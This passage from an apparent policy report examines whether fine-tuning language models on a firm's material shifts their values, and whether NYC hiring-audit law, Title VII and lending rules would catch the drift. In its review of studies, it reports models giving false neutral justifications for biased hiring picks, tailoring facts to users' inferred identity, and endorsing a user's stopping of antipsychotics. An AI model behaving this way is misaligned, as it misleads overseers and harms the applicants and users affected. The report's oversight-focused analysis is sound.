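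For our purposes, it is more useful to compare the same model's decisions under different outlooks. Keita and colleagues did something like this with two recruiter personas. One was an ordinary recruiter who relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in bias, and the other was a senior HR expert who used standardised frameworks and had received ethics or fairness training. The salary gap persisted under both, and the senior expert's gap was larger than the ordinary recruiter's in some models and smaller in others. A declared commitment to fairness therefore did not shift decisions in a consistent direction.

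Part of that gap came from wording rather than identity. The male versions used phrases like "technical lead", while the female versions used phrases like "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues swapped the phrases separately from the names and pronouns. Male-coded phrases raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and persona, while a male name and pronouns raised it in only four. An HR assistant trained to value a certain style of leadership might weigh such phrases differently without reacting to anyone's sex, and this could still affect one sex more than the other.

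A firm's description of itself may also affect its model's decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple screening task in which anti-bias instructions had kept race and gender gaps small. They then added context a real employer would supply: a company name and location, a description of company culture from firms such as Meta and General Motors, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

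This hiring experiment is the closest to the HR training set, because a culture description is a statement of what a firm values. It shows that a model can appear even-handed in a test without company context, then treat groups differently once an employer adds its own material. It doesn't show that values caused the gaps, because the context changed in several ways and particular combinations had unpredictable effects.

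Karvonen and Marks also located the patterns in a model's internal activity that track race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps then fell below 2.5% in every setting they tested. So the models had been inferring applicants' race and gender, sometimes from details as slight as a college affiliation, and using them in their decisions.

Recruiters who read the model's explanations would not have noticed the bias, because the model gave neutral reasons for biased outcomes. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes the same problem in choices between equally qualified candidates, where some models justified their pick by citing "better formatting" even though the CVs were formatted similarly. In the same tests, several models selected minority candidates more often when forced to choose, but GPT-5 showed negligible differences, so large demographic gaps are not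 inevitable in these systems.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) compared scores for fictitious applicants from five US states. Minority applicants scored significantly higher only if they came from the two Democratic-voting states, and the penalty for Black men seemed larger in the three Republican-voting ones. The model may have adjusted its treatment of race to each state's politics, but the five states differ in many other ways, and the paper calls the evidence only suggestive.

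### When a CV mentions politics

Political discrimination by human selectors is well documented. In a field experiment published in 2015, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift sent CVs to employers in one strongly liberal and one strongly conservative US county. CVs that signalled the locally unpopular party received fewer callbacks than CVs that signalled no party. The same year, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood reported an experiment in which Americans with a party allegiance chose between two fictional students for a scholarship. About four in five picked the student from their own party, and many did so even when the other student had better grades.

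*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable test of language models. The researchers took 334 CVs from information technology, teaching and construction, and added names that suggested a race and a sex. They also added a sentence to some copies saying that the applicant was proud to support the Democratic or Republican Party through volunteer work. They then asked the models to answer yes or no to whether each CV suited its job category, and compared how often each group's suitable CVs got a yes.

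The experiment found no significant gap by race or sex, but GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats for teaching jobs by 30 percentage points. An early version of Claude also favoured Democrats, while Google's Bard treated both parties' supporters almost identically. An audit of race and sex could have passed all three models, even though GPT-3.5 would have turned away many suitable Republican teachers. With about a hundred CVs in each job category, the experiment could have missed small racial or sex gaps, but not gaps as large as the political one.

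The political gap disappeared when Veldanda and colleagues had each model first summarise the CVs, keeping whatever mattered for employment, and then classify the summaries. The only significant gap left across all the models and attributes concerned pregnancy. The omission of politics from the summaries doesn't seem to fully explain this result. GPT-3.5's summaries mostly left it out, but between 18% and 38% of Claude's still mentioned it, and the team found little bias even in summaries that kept the sensitive details. They suggest that a summary helps the model attend to relevant information. For an employer, this method is cheap and promising, but nobody has shown that it works on a model that has drifted.

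This experiment tested vendor models from 2023 rather than customised ones, and research since then has concentrated on race and sex. When Karvonen and Marks reviewed work on other kinds of hiring bias in 2025, they cited no other experiment on political affiliation. If a model already favours Democrats, training that moves it left might widen the gap, and training that moves it right might close or reverse it. That is a guess, because the views a model expresses on a party's policies are not the same as its treatment of the party's volunteers.

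### Advice that leaves no decision to count

The evidence is strongest on the advice route, because value tests examine the text a model writes. Graham and colleagues asked the model they had trained on right-leaning economics what it thought about Black people. Its answer attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not continuing discrimination. A staff assistant with the same leaning might answer quite differently when an employee asks whether a pay gap is worth reporting. The employee might then decide not to complain, and the firm's only record would be the chat.

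Their supplement-marketing model could produce text far removed from its commercial purpose. Its training answers promoted collagen and electrolytes, and stayed within doses used in published studies. After training, the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic drugs while the user was describing grandiose delusions. The researchers wrote that prompt to provoke a failure, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would meet one. It does show that harm by this route can be serious even without any selection or refusal.

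Models can also give different advice depending on who asks. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, varied the signs of identity in users' writing across questions on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. They were more likely to shift factual answers in a conservative direction for older users and in a liberal direction for younger ones. These were vendor models, so the differences existed before any customer's fine-tuning. A firm testing its chatbot for drift would need to vary the apparent identity of the user as well as the questions.

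Slanted text can then influence the people who read it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports experiments in which discussing political questions with partisan chatbots affected participants' opinions and decisions. In a firm, the reader may be a hiring manager. Keita and colleagues had their models write a short recommendation for each CV, and the recommendations for the female versions used more words about warmth and fewer about assertiveness. Most of that difference followed the descriptive phrases in the CVs, but a manager who read only the recommendation would not see this. Drift in written text could affect a decision this way even if the model's scores never changed.

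### Do stated values predict behaviour?

There is good reason to doubt that a shift on a political questionnaire will carry over into a task. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten frontier models rated themselves on a standard values questionnaire and then made choices in realistic scenarios. The values they endorsed only weakly matched the values expressed in their choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) makes a similar comparison across 12 countries and 11 social topics. A model states how much it agrees with a value, then chooses between an action that fits the value and one that goes against it.

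Part of the mismatch may come from the questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six frontier models three well-known political surveys and varied only the identity of the person asking. The measured leaning depended partly on who the model inferred was asking. A batch of CVs contains no questioner, so a leaning found in the survey might not appear in the ranking. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against treating a model's answers as stable attitudes, because simple persona instructions changed which messages the model endorsed.

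Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning a model on politically neutral data shifted its scores on this popular test no differently from fine-tuning on political data. If so, a changed score is poor evidence of changed politics. This objection applies less to the GPT-4.1 results, because the left-leaning and right-leaning training sets moved answers in opposite directions and the balanced business set barely moved them. But those results also come from answers to questions rather than decisions.

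Even a real political leaning may have little effect on a model's decisions in an ordinary task. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 32 models vote on 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Every model was to the left of the court's moderate conservatives, yet most agreed with Democratic-appointed and Republican-appointed justices at similar rates, because so many cases are unanimous or nearly so. CV screening is probably similar. A model with almost any ideology will rank a qualified accountant above an unqualified one, so drift would affect the close calls, which in a competitive search decide who gets the last few interviews.

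Firms can narrow that room further with structured prompts, such as by having the model score each applicant separately against fixed criteria. Rozado notes that in an earlier study, models favoured women when they compared two CVs but rated men and women almost equally when they scored each CV alone. The experiment with CV summaries also supports using structured prompts. However, they don't always work. Karvonen and Marks used a plain yes-or-no format with explicit instructions against bias, and the gaps still appeared once they added company details.

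The best evidence that trained-in values affect decisions about people comes from Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They fine-tuned three open-weight models only on survey ratings. For each of ten basic values, such as security or achievement, they trained a copy to give that value the lowest rating and keep its other ratings unchanged. They trained a control copy the same way, but with all its original ratings. Both copies then judged real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer has recently got out of debt and refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model trained to rate security lowest should be more likely to blame the writer.

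Nie and colleagues measured gain as the amount of probability that moved towards the expected verdict, minus any that moved away from it. The average gain over the seven values with enough test cases was 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3. Gains also varied widely between individual values. Lowering the rating for security produced a gain of 61% in Qwen3 but only 11% in Falcon3. Lowering the rating for conformity changed the survey answers of all three models but did not move any model's verdicts in the expected direction. A value test can therefore detect a real change that has no matching effect on judgement, and the size of the effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

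The training used 16,000 survey examples that openly targeted the values, which is much more direct than training on an HR handbook. The results also depended on the training method, as direct preference optimisation on the same survey statements produced average gains of about 1% or less and moved Llama 3.1 in the wrong direction. The verdicts concern strangers' quarrels, with no comparison between men and women or between racial groups.

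### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model and then run both a value test and a demographic outcome audit on it, which is the central gap in the evidence. Graham and colleagues measured drift in detail but reported no test on job or loan applicants. Nie and colleagues examined how changed values affected judgements but did not compare demographic groups. Keita and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks, compared groups in hiring but did not fine-tune their models on a firm's material. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* comes close, since it trains models with political group labels and checks fairness across ideological groups, but its tasks are predicting people's gender and simulating votes.

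Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, tested the effect of changed values with a questionnaire but did not ask models to make decisions about people. They prompted twelve models to endorse or reject moral values and recorded large shifts on the Political Compass. Endorsing respect for authority, for example, moved the models strongly towards the authoritarian end.

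The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A team could extend the value test with paired CVs to race and sex, and apply it to an HR-trained model whose drift it had already measured. The result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can alter choices for reasons largely unrelated to values. Graham and colleagues asked their economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The vendor model chose the right-hand or equivalent option 47% of the time, compared with 54% or 55% for versions with right-leaning training and 39% to 42% for versions with left-leaning training. These differences may reflect only a shallow association between words.

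A similar quirk could affect a shortlist. Rozado found that most models tend to prefer whichever candidate the prompt lists first, and in the forced-choice test on GPT-4.1, right-leaning training strengthened the tendency to pick the first option. If fine-tuning had the same effect on our employer's CV ranking, an applicant's chances would depend more on their place in the batch. If the employer also listed applicants alphabetically and surnames differed between ethnic groups, the impact ratio could change for reasons unrelated to the model's values.

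## Would a hiring bias audit detect the change?

A hiring bias audit would detect ideological drift only if the drift harmed one sex, race or ethnic group more than another, and even then it could miss the harm in a single firm's model. New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test case because it requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools and specifies the calculations. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a model with known drift, but the formulas are simple enough to work out what one would show.

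### Which tools the law covers

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates for a job or promotion. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, they have published a summary of the results, and they have notified the candidates. The law applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city or the employment agency is located there.

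The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines such a tool as one that uses machine learning or a similar technique to make a prediction or classification, and delivers the result as a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The definition also requires that the employer rely heavily on that output, which means using it alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

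Our employer's CV ranking is a simplified output, so coverage depends on how the recruiters use it. The employer needs an audit if the top thirty names automatically get interviews, but probably not if recruiters give the ranking the same weight as a writing test. Drift could still decide close calls in the second case. The law doesn't cover the assistant that answers staff questions, because it doesn't assess anyone. CV summaries are harder to classify. A prose summary is not obviously a score or a ranking, but one that advises an interview looks a lot like a recommendation.

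The law also leaves out the earliest stage of recruitment. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a firm doesn't need an audit to use a tool that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, since those people are not yet candidates. A drifted model could therefore choose whom to approach about a job without being audited.

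Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether they meet the definition. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* describes firms that shelved audits after the final rule changed the definition in April 2023, on the grounds that their staff had enough say in hiring decisions. Some of them may be right, but a recruiter who reads a model's ranking before the CVs has probably taken in some of the model's preferences, whatever weight the ranking formally carries.

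### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women or Asian men.

The combinations can reveal a disparity that the broader categories hide, but some of them contain very few people. The rule's example covers 2,571 applicants to several employers. Women's impact ratio is 0.979, and no racial or ethnic group's ratio is below 0.84. Native American women, however, have a ratio of 0.789, because the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, or about 51 people here, so the results might omit this ratio.

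The auditor must state how many applicants were left out of the calculations because their sex or race is unknown. Employers cannot fill in the missing data by guessing from names, since the department's FAQ rules out inferred demographic data.

The required categories do not include political views, or religion, age and disability, which federal law protects. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor could also compare results for applicants whose applications suggest different viewpoints. However, the rule does not require this comparison, and an employer paying for the audit has little reason to request it.

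### A drifted model in the audit

Suppose 500 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The vendor model selects 200 from A and 190 from B, which gives selection rates of 40% and 38% and an impact ratio of 0.95. After fine-tuning, the model rejects everyone whose CV contains a cue to a certain viewpoint, such as volunteering for a gun-rights group. Assume that the vendor model selected people with the cue at the same rate as the rest of their group, and that the employer doesn't fill the places they would have taken.

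If 10% of each group carries the cue, selections fall to 180 and 171, and the ratio is still 0.95. The model has gone from selecting 39 of these hundred volunteers to selecting none, and the audit result has not changed at all. It changes only if the cue is more common in one group than in the other. When a share *p* of group A and a share *q* of group B carry it,

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

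If the share is 10% in A and 40% in B, selections fall to 180 and 114 and the ratio drops to 0.63. If the share in A stays at 10%, the ratio falls below 0.8 once the share in B exceeds about 24%.

| Effect of the cue | Share with the cue, A / B | Selected, A / B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendor model) | any | 200 / 190 | 0.95 |
| Certain rejection | 10% / 10% | 180 / 171 | 0.95 |
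| Certain rejection | 10% / 40% | 180 / 114 | 0.63 |
| Chances halved | 10% / 40% | 190 / 152 | 0.80 |
| Certain rejection | 15% / 10% | 170 / 171 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the cue is slightly more common in the group with the higher selection rate, so rejecting everyone who has it narrows the gap between the groups. The employer could publish a better ratio than the year before, even though 49 people lost an interview because of their views.

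Assuming that the drifted model rejects everyone with the cue is extreme. If it only halves their chances, even the very uneven split of 10% and 40% gives a ratio of exactly 0.80, which is not below the line. The ratio also stays the same if the employer fills the lost interview places from the remaining applicants in both groups at the same relative rates as before.

Few, if any, campaign groups are likely to appear on 40% of one demographic group's CVs and 10% of another's. A broader cue, such as how applicants describe their work, might come closer to that gap. Possible examples are "technical lead" and "people manager", phrases that Keita and colleagues varied in their salary experiment. An outcome audit is therefore more likely to detect drift in the wording a model favours in managers' CVs than drift in its political leanings.

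The number of applicants matters as well. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, analysts commonly calculate

*z* = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

where *r* is the selection rate for both groups together and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants. A *z* of 1.96 or more is the usual threshold for statistical significance. Selecting 180 people from A and 114 from B gives 4.6, well above it. With only 50 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, *z* would be about 1.4, so a small employer with the same drift could reasonably put the gap down to luck. The department's FAQ sets no threshold for significance and leaves the question to the auditor.

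### When the tool gives scores

Many screening tools, such as a language model that marks CVs out of 100, produce scores and leave the employer to set the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each category's scoring rate by the highest one to get its impact ratio.

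A uniform change in scores does not affect this measure. If fine-tuning makes the model mark every CV ten points lower, the median also falls by ten points and the same people remain above it. That would be harmless if the employer always interviewed the top thirty applicants. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, the drop could exclude far more women than men, even though the scoring rates would not change.

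Scoring rates also ignore how far above or below the median people are. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the twenty highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview. In the consultation comments on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the company Holistic AI warned that scores clustered around two values could make the measure misleading, but the city kept the median.

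Drift could easily have this kind of effect. A model that becomes biased against a viewpoint might push applicants who were already below the median to the bottom of the list, without changing any scoring rate. It might also lower strong applicants' scores by a few points, so that they stay above the median but no longer get interviews.

The rule's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". A model's outlook could influence such a rating more than it could a test of typing speed, because rating culture fit requires some standard of who belongs at the firm. In the example, 168 people receive scores, and four of the seven racial and ethnic categories have ratios below 0.8. The ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. Among Asian women, 3 of 12 score above the median, for a ratio of 0.33. These figures only illustrate the calculation, and the rule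 attaches no consequence to them.

### Whose decisions go into the audit

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has assessed. The records may come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. According to the department's FAQ, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

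Pooling makes one employer's drift very hard to find. Suppose one employer's drifted model selects 180 people from group A and 114 from group B, so the ratio of its selection rates is 0.63. If nine other employers of the same size use versions that still select 200 and 190, the pooled selection rates are 39.6% and 36.5%. All ten employers can then publish the pooled ratio of 0.92.

Real hiring data shows the same masking. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job. The model scored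 each applicant, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which would not normally prompt further scrutiny. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

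Sorting the positions by occupation did not reveal much more. In management jobs, for example, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, although about one position in seven showed a significant disparity. To show how totals can hide such disparities, the researchers give the extreme example of a tool that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. The totals for each sex could still match.

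The disparities were probably larger than measured, because about 60% of the applicants had not reported their race and the analysis left out every position with fewer than 30 applicants who had. However, the researchers had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether the models assessed candidates poorly.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios separately for each position, and they note that this may contradict New York's guidance. In the city's example, a vendor provides data from multiple employers, and the calculation appears to combine it.

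The pymetrics models were not fine-tuned language models, and the study did not follow any model through a change, so it provides evidence about pooling but little about drift. The models still closely resemble customised ones, because each client influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples, much as our employer chooses its fifty HR answers. If a tool vendor lets hundreds of clients fine-tune a CV screener and commissions one audit for all of them, the average could hide a few badly drifted versions in the same way. It is unclear whether the rule allows this, because the rule permits pooling among users of the same tool without defining when two customised versions are the same tool.

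The study also found a harm that impact ratios don't measure. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected by chance if the decisions were independent. When an earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. A shared vendor seems to partly explain the higher rate, and 42 of the pymetrics models were used for positions at more than one company. If a widely used screener drifted against gun-rights volunteers, they could face the same bias at one employer after another. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people who are repeatedly rejected need not share any trait that discrimination law protects.

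### Does retraining trigger a new audit?

Neither the rule nor the FAQ contains a clause on changes to the model. The only deadline is that an employer may not use a tool more than a year after the tool's last audit. An employer that fine-tunes its model two months after an audit can apparently rely on the old results for another ten months.

A counterargument is that the law requires an audit of the tool the employer actually uses, and a model with new weights may be a different tool. If so, the employer would need a new audit before using it on candidates. But the rule doesn't explain when a changed model counts as a new tool, and employers have an obvious interest in treating a retrained model as the old one. An outsider couldn't settle the question from the public summary, which must give the audit date, the data source, the rates and ratios, and the date the employer began using the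 tool, but need not name the vendor model or mention fine-tuning.

The city does not seem about to close this gap. Its rules website still lists the text that took effect on July 5, 2023 as the adopted version, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its main page on the law, mentions no amendment. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists planned changes to the chapter that contains the hiring rules. These cover hidden fees, tax preparers, subscriptions and funeral prices, but not hiring tools.

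Even the next yearly audit may understate the drift, because its records include decisions from before the change. Suppose the model drifts at the start of March, applications arrive evenly through the year, and the ratio for each month's decisions falls from 0.95 to 0.63. An audit of that calendar year would show a ratio of about 0.69. But an employer that has used its tool for three years may submit all three years of records, and the rule gives an example of an employer doing so. If only the last ten months of those records come from the drifted model, the employer would publish a reassuring ratio of 0.87 while following the rule exactly.

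Employers without enough records for a statistically significant audit may use test data, such as made-up CVs. The department's FAQ requires only an explanation of the data's source. If the test CVs differ only in names and qualifications and contain no viewpoint cues, the drifted and undrifted models could score them identically. An advantage of test data over real records is that an auditor can run the same CVs through the model before and after fine-tuning, so any difference in scores can't come from a change in applicants. The rule does not require that comparison, and it forbids employers with enough records from relying on an audit that uses test data.

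### No pass mark and little enforcement

Even if an audit produces a ratio of 0.63, the employer must publish the figure but may go on using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark and, according to the department's FAQ, requires no specific action in response to the results. The main pressure comes from publicity and from the risk that a rejected applicant's lawyer will read the summary.

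Employers must also give candidates at least ten business days' notice of the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. An employer that doesn't know its model has drifted won't know to list applicants' views among them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

The city has barely enforced even these duties. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality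 of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public postings, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made twelve test calls to the city's helpline, nine went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Complaints are a particularly poor way to find drift because rejected applicants can't see the model, its training or the other candidates' results.

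The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether employers carry out their yearly audits and to use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. But Timko and Schmidt write that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources.

That may be changing. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department around the start of 2026, and it has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DLA Piper says fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. An inspector who asks for a demonstration might well learn that an employer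 has fine-tuned its model since the last audit, but probably could not call this a violation under the current rule.

### What Title VII adds

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, provides the legal consequences that the city's law lacks. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that Title VII forbids deliberate discrimination and also practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and Congress confirmed this in 1991. New York's rule describes its calculations as consistent with the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

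Title VII could apply to drift that a New York audit would miss, for two reasons. First, the Guidelines apply the ratio to each job at each employer, so results from nine other firms could not mask our employer's ratio of 0.63. Second, Title VII protects religion. If fine-tuning made the model mark down applicants who mention a church youth group, they might have a claim even though the city's audit has no category for religion. The employer would find it hard to argue that rejecting them, or gun-rights volunteers, is necessary for choosing a good accountant.

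But Title VII does not require anyone to run a test. People can use it once they suspect discrimination and can obtain the figures to support a claim. Like the audit, it would not catch bias based on a secular political cue that is equally common in every protected group.

An employer that discovers a disparity caused by drift has an unusually easy remedy: it can go back to the vendor model or fine-tune again with different examples. Neither option changes anyone's score because of a protected characteristic, whereas adjusting scores by race or sex to improve an impact ratio could itself be disparate treatment. But to choose this remedy, the employer must know that fine-tuning caused the disparity, and an impact ratio for the customised model alone cannot show this.

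### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government is now much less likely to look for such disparities. In 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which told agencies to reconsider investigations that rest on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* reports that the resulting changes have come largely at the Justice Department and the EEOC. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they may have to gather evidence without an agency's help.

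The EEOC is bringing fewer cases overall. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, similar to the year before and part of a longer decline. That count covers every kind of discrimination, so it doesn't show how many disparate-impact cases the agency has dropped. Drift cases would probably be among the first affected by the change in priorities, because there is seldom evidence of intent behind a fine-tuned model's preferences.

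Less data may be available for audits, too. The National Law Review reports that, besides withdrawing the Guidelines' advice on interpretation, the EEOC plans to rescind their record-keeping requirements. Without those records, an employer that wants to calculate an impact ratio may be unable to. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that the planned rescissions would "leave a void that will sow uncertainty for employers".

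One of the federal changes could affect New York's audit directly. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the reports in which employers state the demographics of their workforce, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Ogletree, another employment law firm, lists the EEO-1 report among those the agency wants to rescind. The city's rule defines its racial and sex categories as whichever ones federal law requires on the EEO-1. The impact-ratio formula would still apply if that report ended, because the city wrote it into its own rule, but the department might have to amend its definition of the categories to clarify which groups an auditor must compare.

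## Would fair-lending and bank model rules detect it?

Federal fair-lending and banking rules would probably not detect ideological drift in a lender's model. Lenders have compared approvals and prices across protected groups largely because a disparity could make them liable. Since July 21, 2026, the main federal credit regulation has stated that no such liability exists. Bank regulators' guidance on testing models excludes generative AI, the kind that can drift. Mortgage law, state law and the duty to explain refusals still offer some chance of detecting the drift.

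### Which lending models can drift

Many credit decisions rely on scoring models, which estimate the chance of default from figures such as income, debts and missed payments. These models can discriminate, but their output contains no positions on policing or taxes that could shift. Ideological drift can occur only in a language model, which a lender might use to summarise applicants' files, draft letters or answer borrowers' questions.

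A language model can also contribute to the decision itself. Suppose a bank fine-tunes one on 200 credit memos written by its most experienced loan officers. The customised model reads small firms' business plans and marks each from 1 to 10 for quality of management. The bank then feeds that mark into an ordinary scoring model, along with the firm's accounts. If the memos share an outlook on what a sensible business owner is like, training could change the marks for reasons that have little to do with repayment. Nobody appears to have tested this, but Graham and colleagues shifted the politics of GPT-4.1's answers with only 62 slanted answers to business questions.

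### What lenders tested, and why

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 first banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, and also protected people who receive public assistance income or have used their rights under federal consumer-credit law. Because of these last two protections, the Act would cover the people harmed if fine-tuning made a model more suspicious of those who receive benefits or dispute their debts. Title VII has no such categories for job applicants, and neither law covers political opinion.

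The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require lenders to run a yearly audit, but they had reason to test for disparate impact because Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised it from 1977 under the name "effects test". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, reproduces the old wording. The test came from employment law, so a lender could defend a disparity by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less disparate practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

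To look for disparities, a lender needs to know each applicant's group. Applications show age and often income from benefits, but outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask about race. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses, although New York City's rules for hiring audits forbid such estimates. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and Black people are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 40 to 60 to 120 to 60, or a probability of 67%. Analysts add up these probabilities over thousands of applicants, so errors about individuals matter less, but systematic errors remain.

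They then compare approval rates and prices, usually with a regression that adjusts for legitimate differences such as credit history. That adjustment could hide drift in our bank's model. If the analyst adjusts for the management mark as though it were a legitimate difference, the regression won't show the disparity that the mark created.

Prices raise a problem of scale. Suppose a drifted model adds half a percentage point to the interest rate of everyone with a certain viewpoint cue, and 10% of one group and 4% of another carry the cue. The average gap between the groups is

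0.5 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 0.03 percentage points

If rates otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap that small would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 19,000 loans to each group, even though each affected borrower would pay the full half point.

The search for less discriminatory alternatives comes closer to a value test. A lender builds several versions of a model, for example by dropping some inputs or reweighting others, and looks for one that predicts default about as well with smaller gaps between groups. For a fine-tuned model, the vendor model is an obvious alternative. If it performed as well with less disparity, the effects test gave the lender a strong reason to go back to it. But this comparison covers only accuracy and protected groups. A drifted model that treated men and women equally but gun-shop owners badly would rank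 above the vendor model if its predictions were slightly better.

### The effects test leaves Regulation B

*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the test does not apply under the Act. The CFPB, the federal agency that now writes Regulation B, published the rule on April 22, about a year after Executive Order 14281, and it took effect on July 21.

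The Bureau argues mainly from the credit Act's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act bans making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The credit Act only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and the Bureau found nothing in it about effects. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on congressional committee reports.

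The CFPB also had practical and constitutional concerns. It argued that lenders who fear liability may take race or sex into account when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. It expected the old test to discourage new products and burden AI developers and users.

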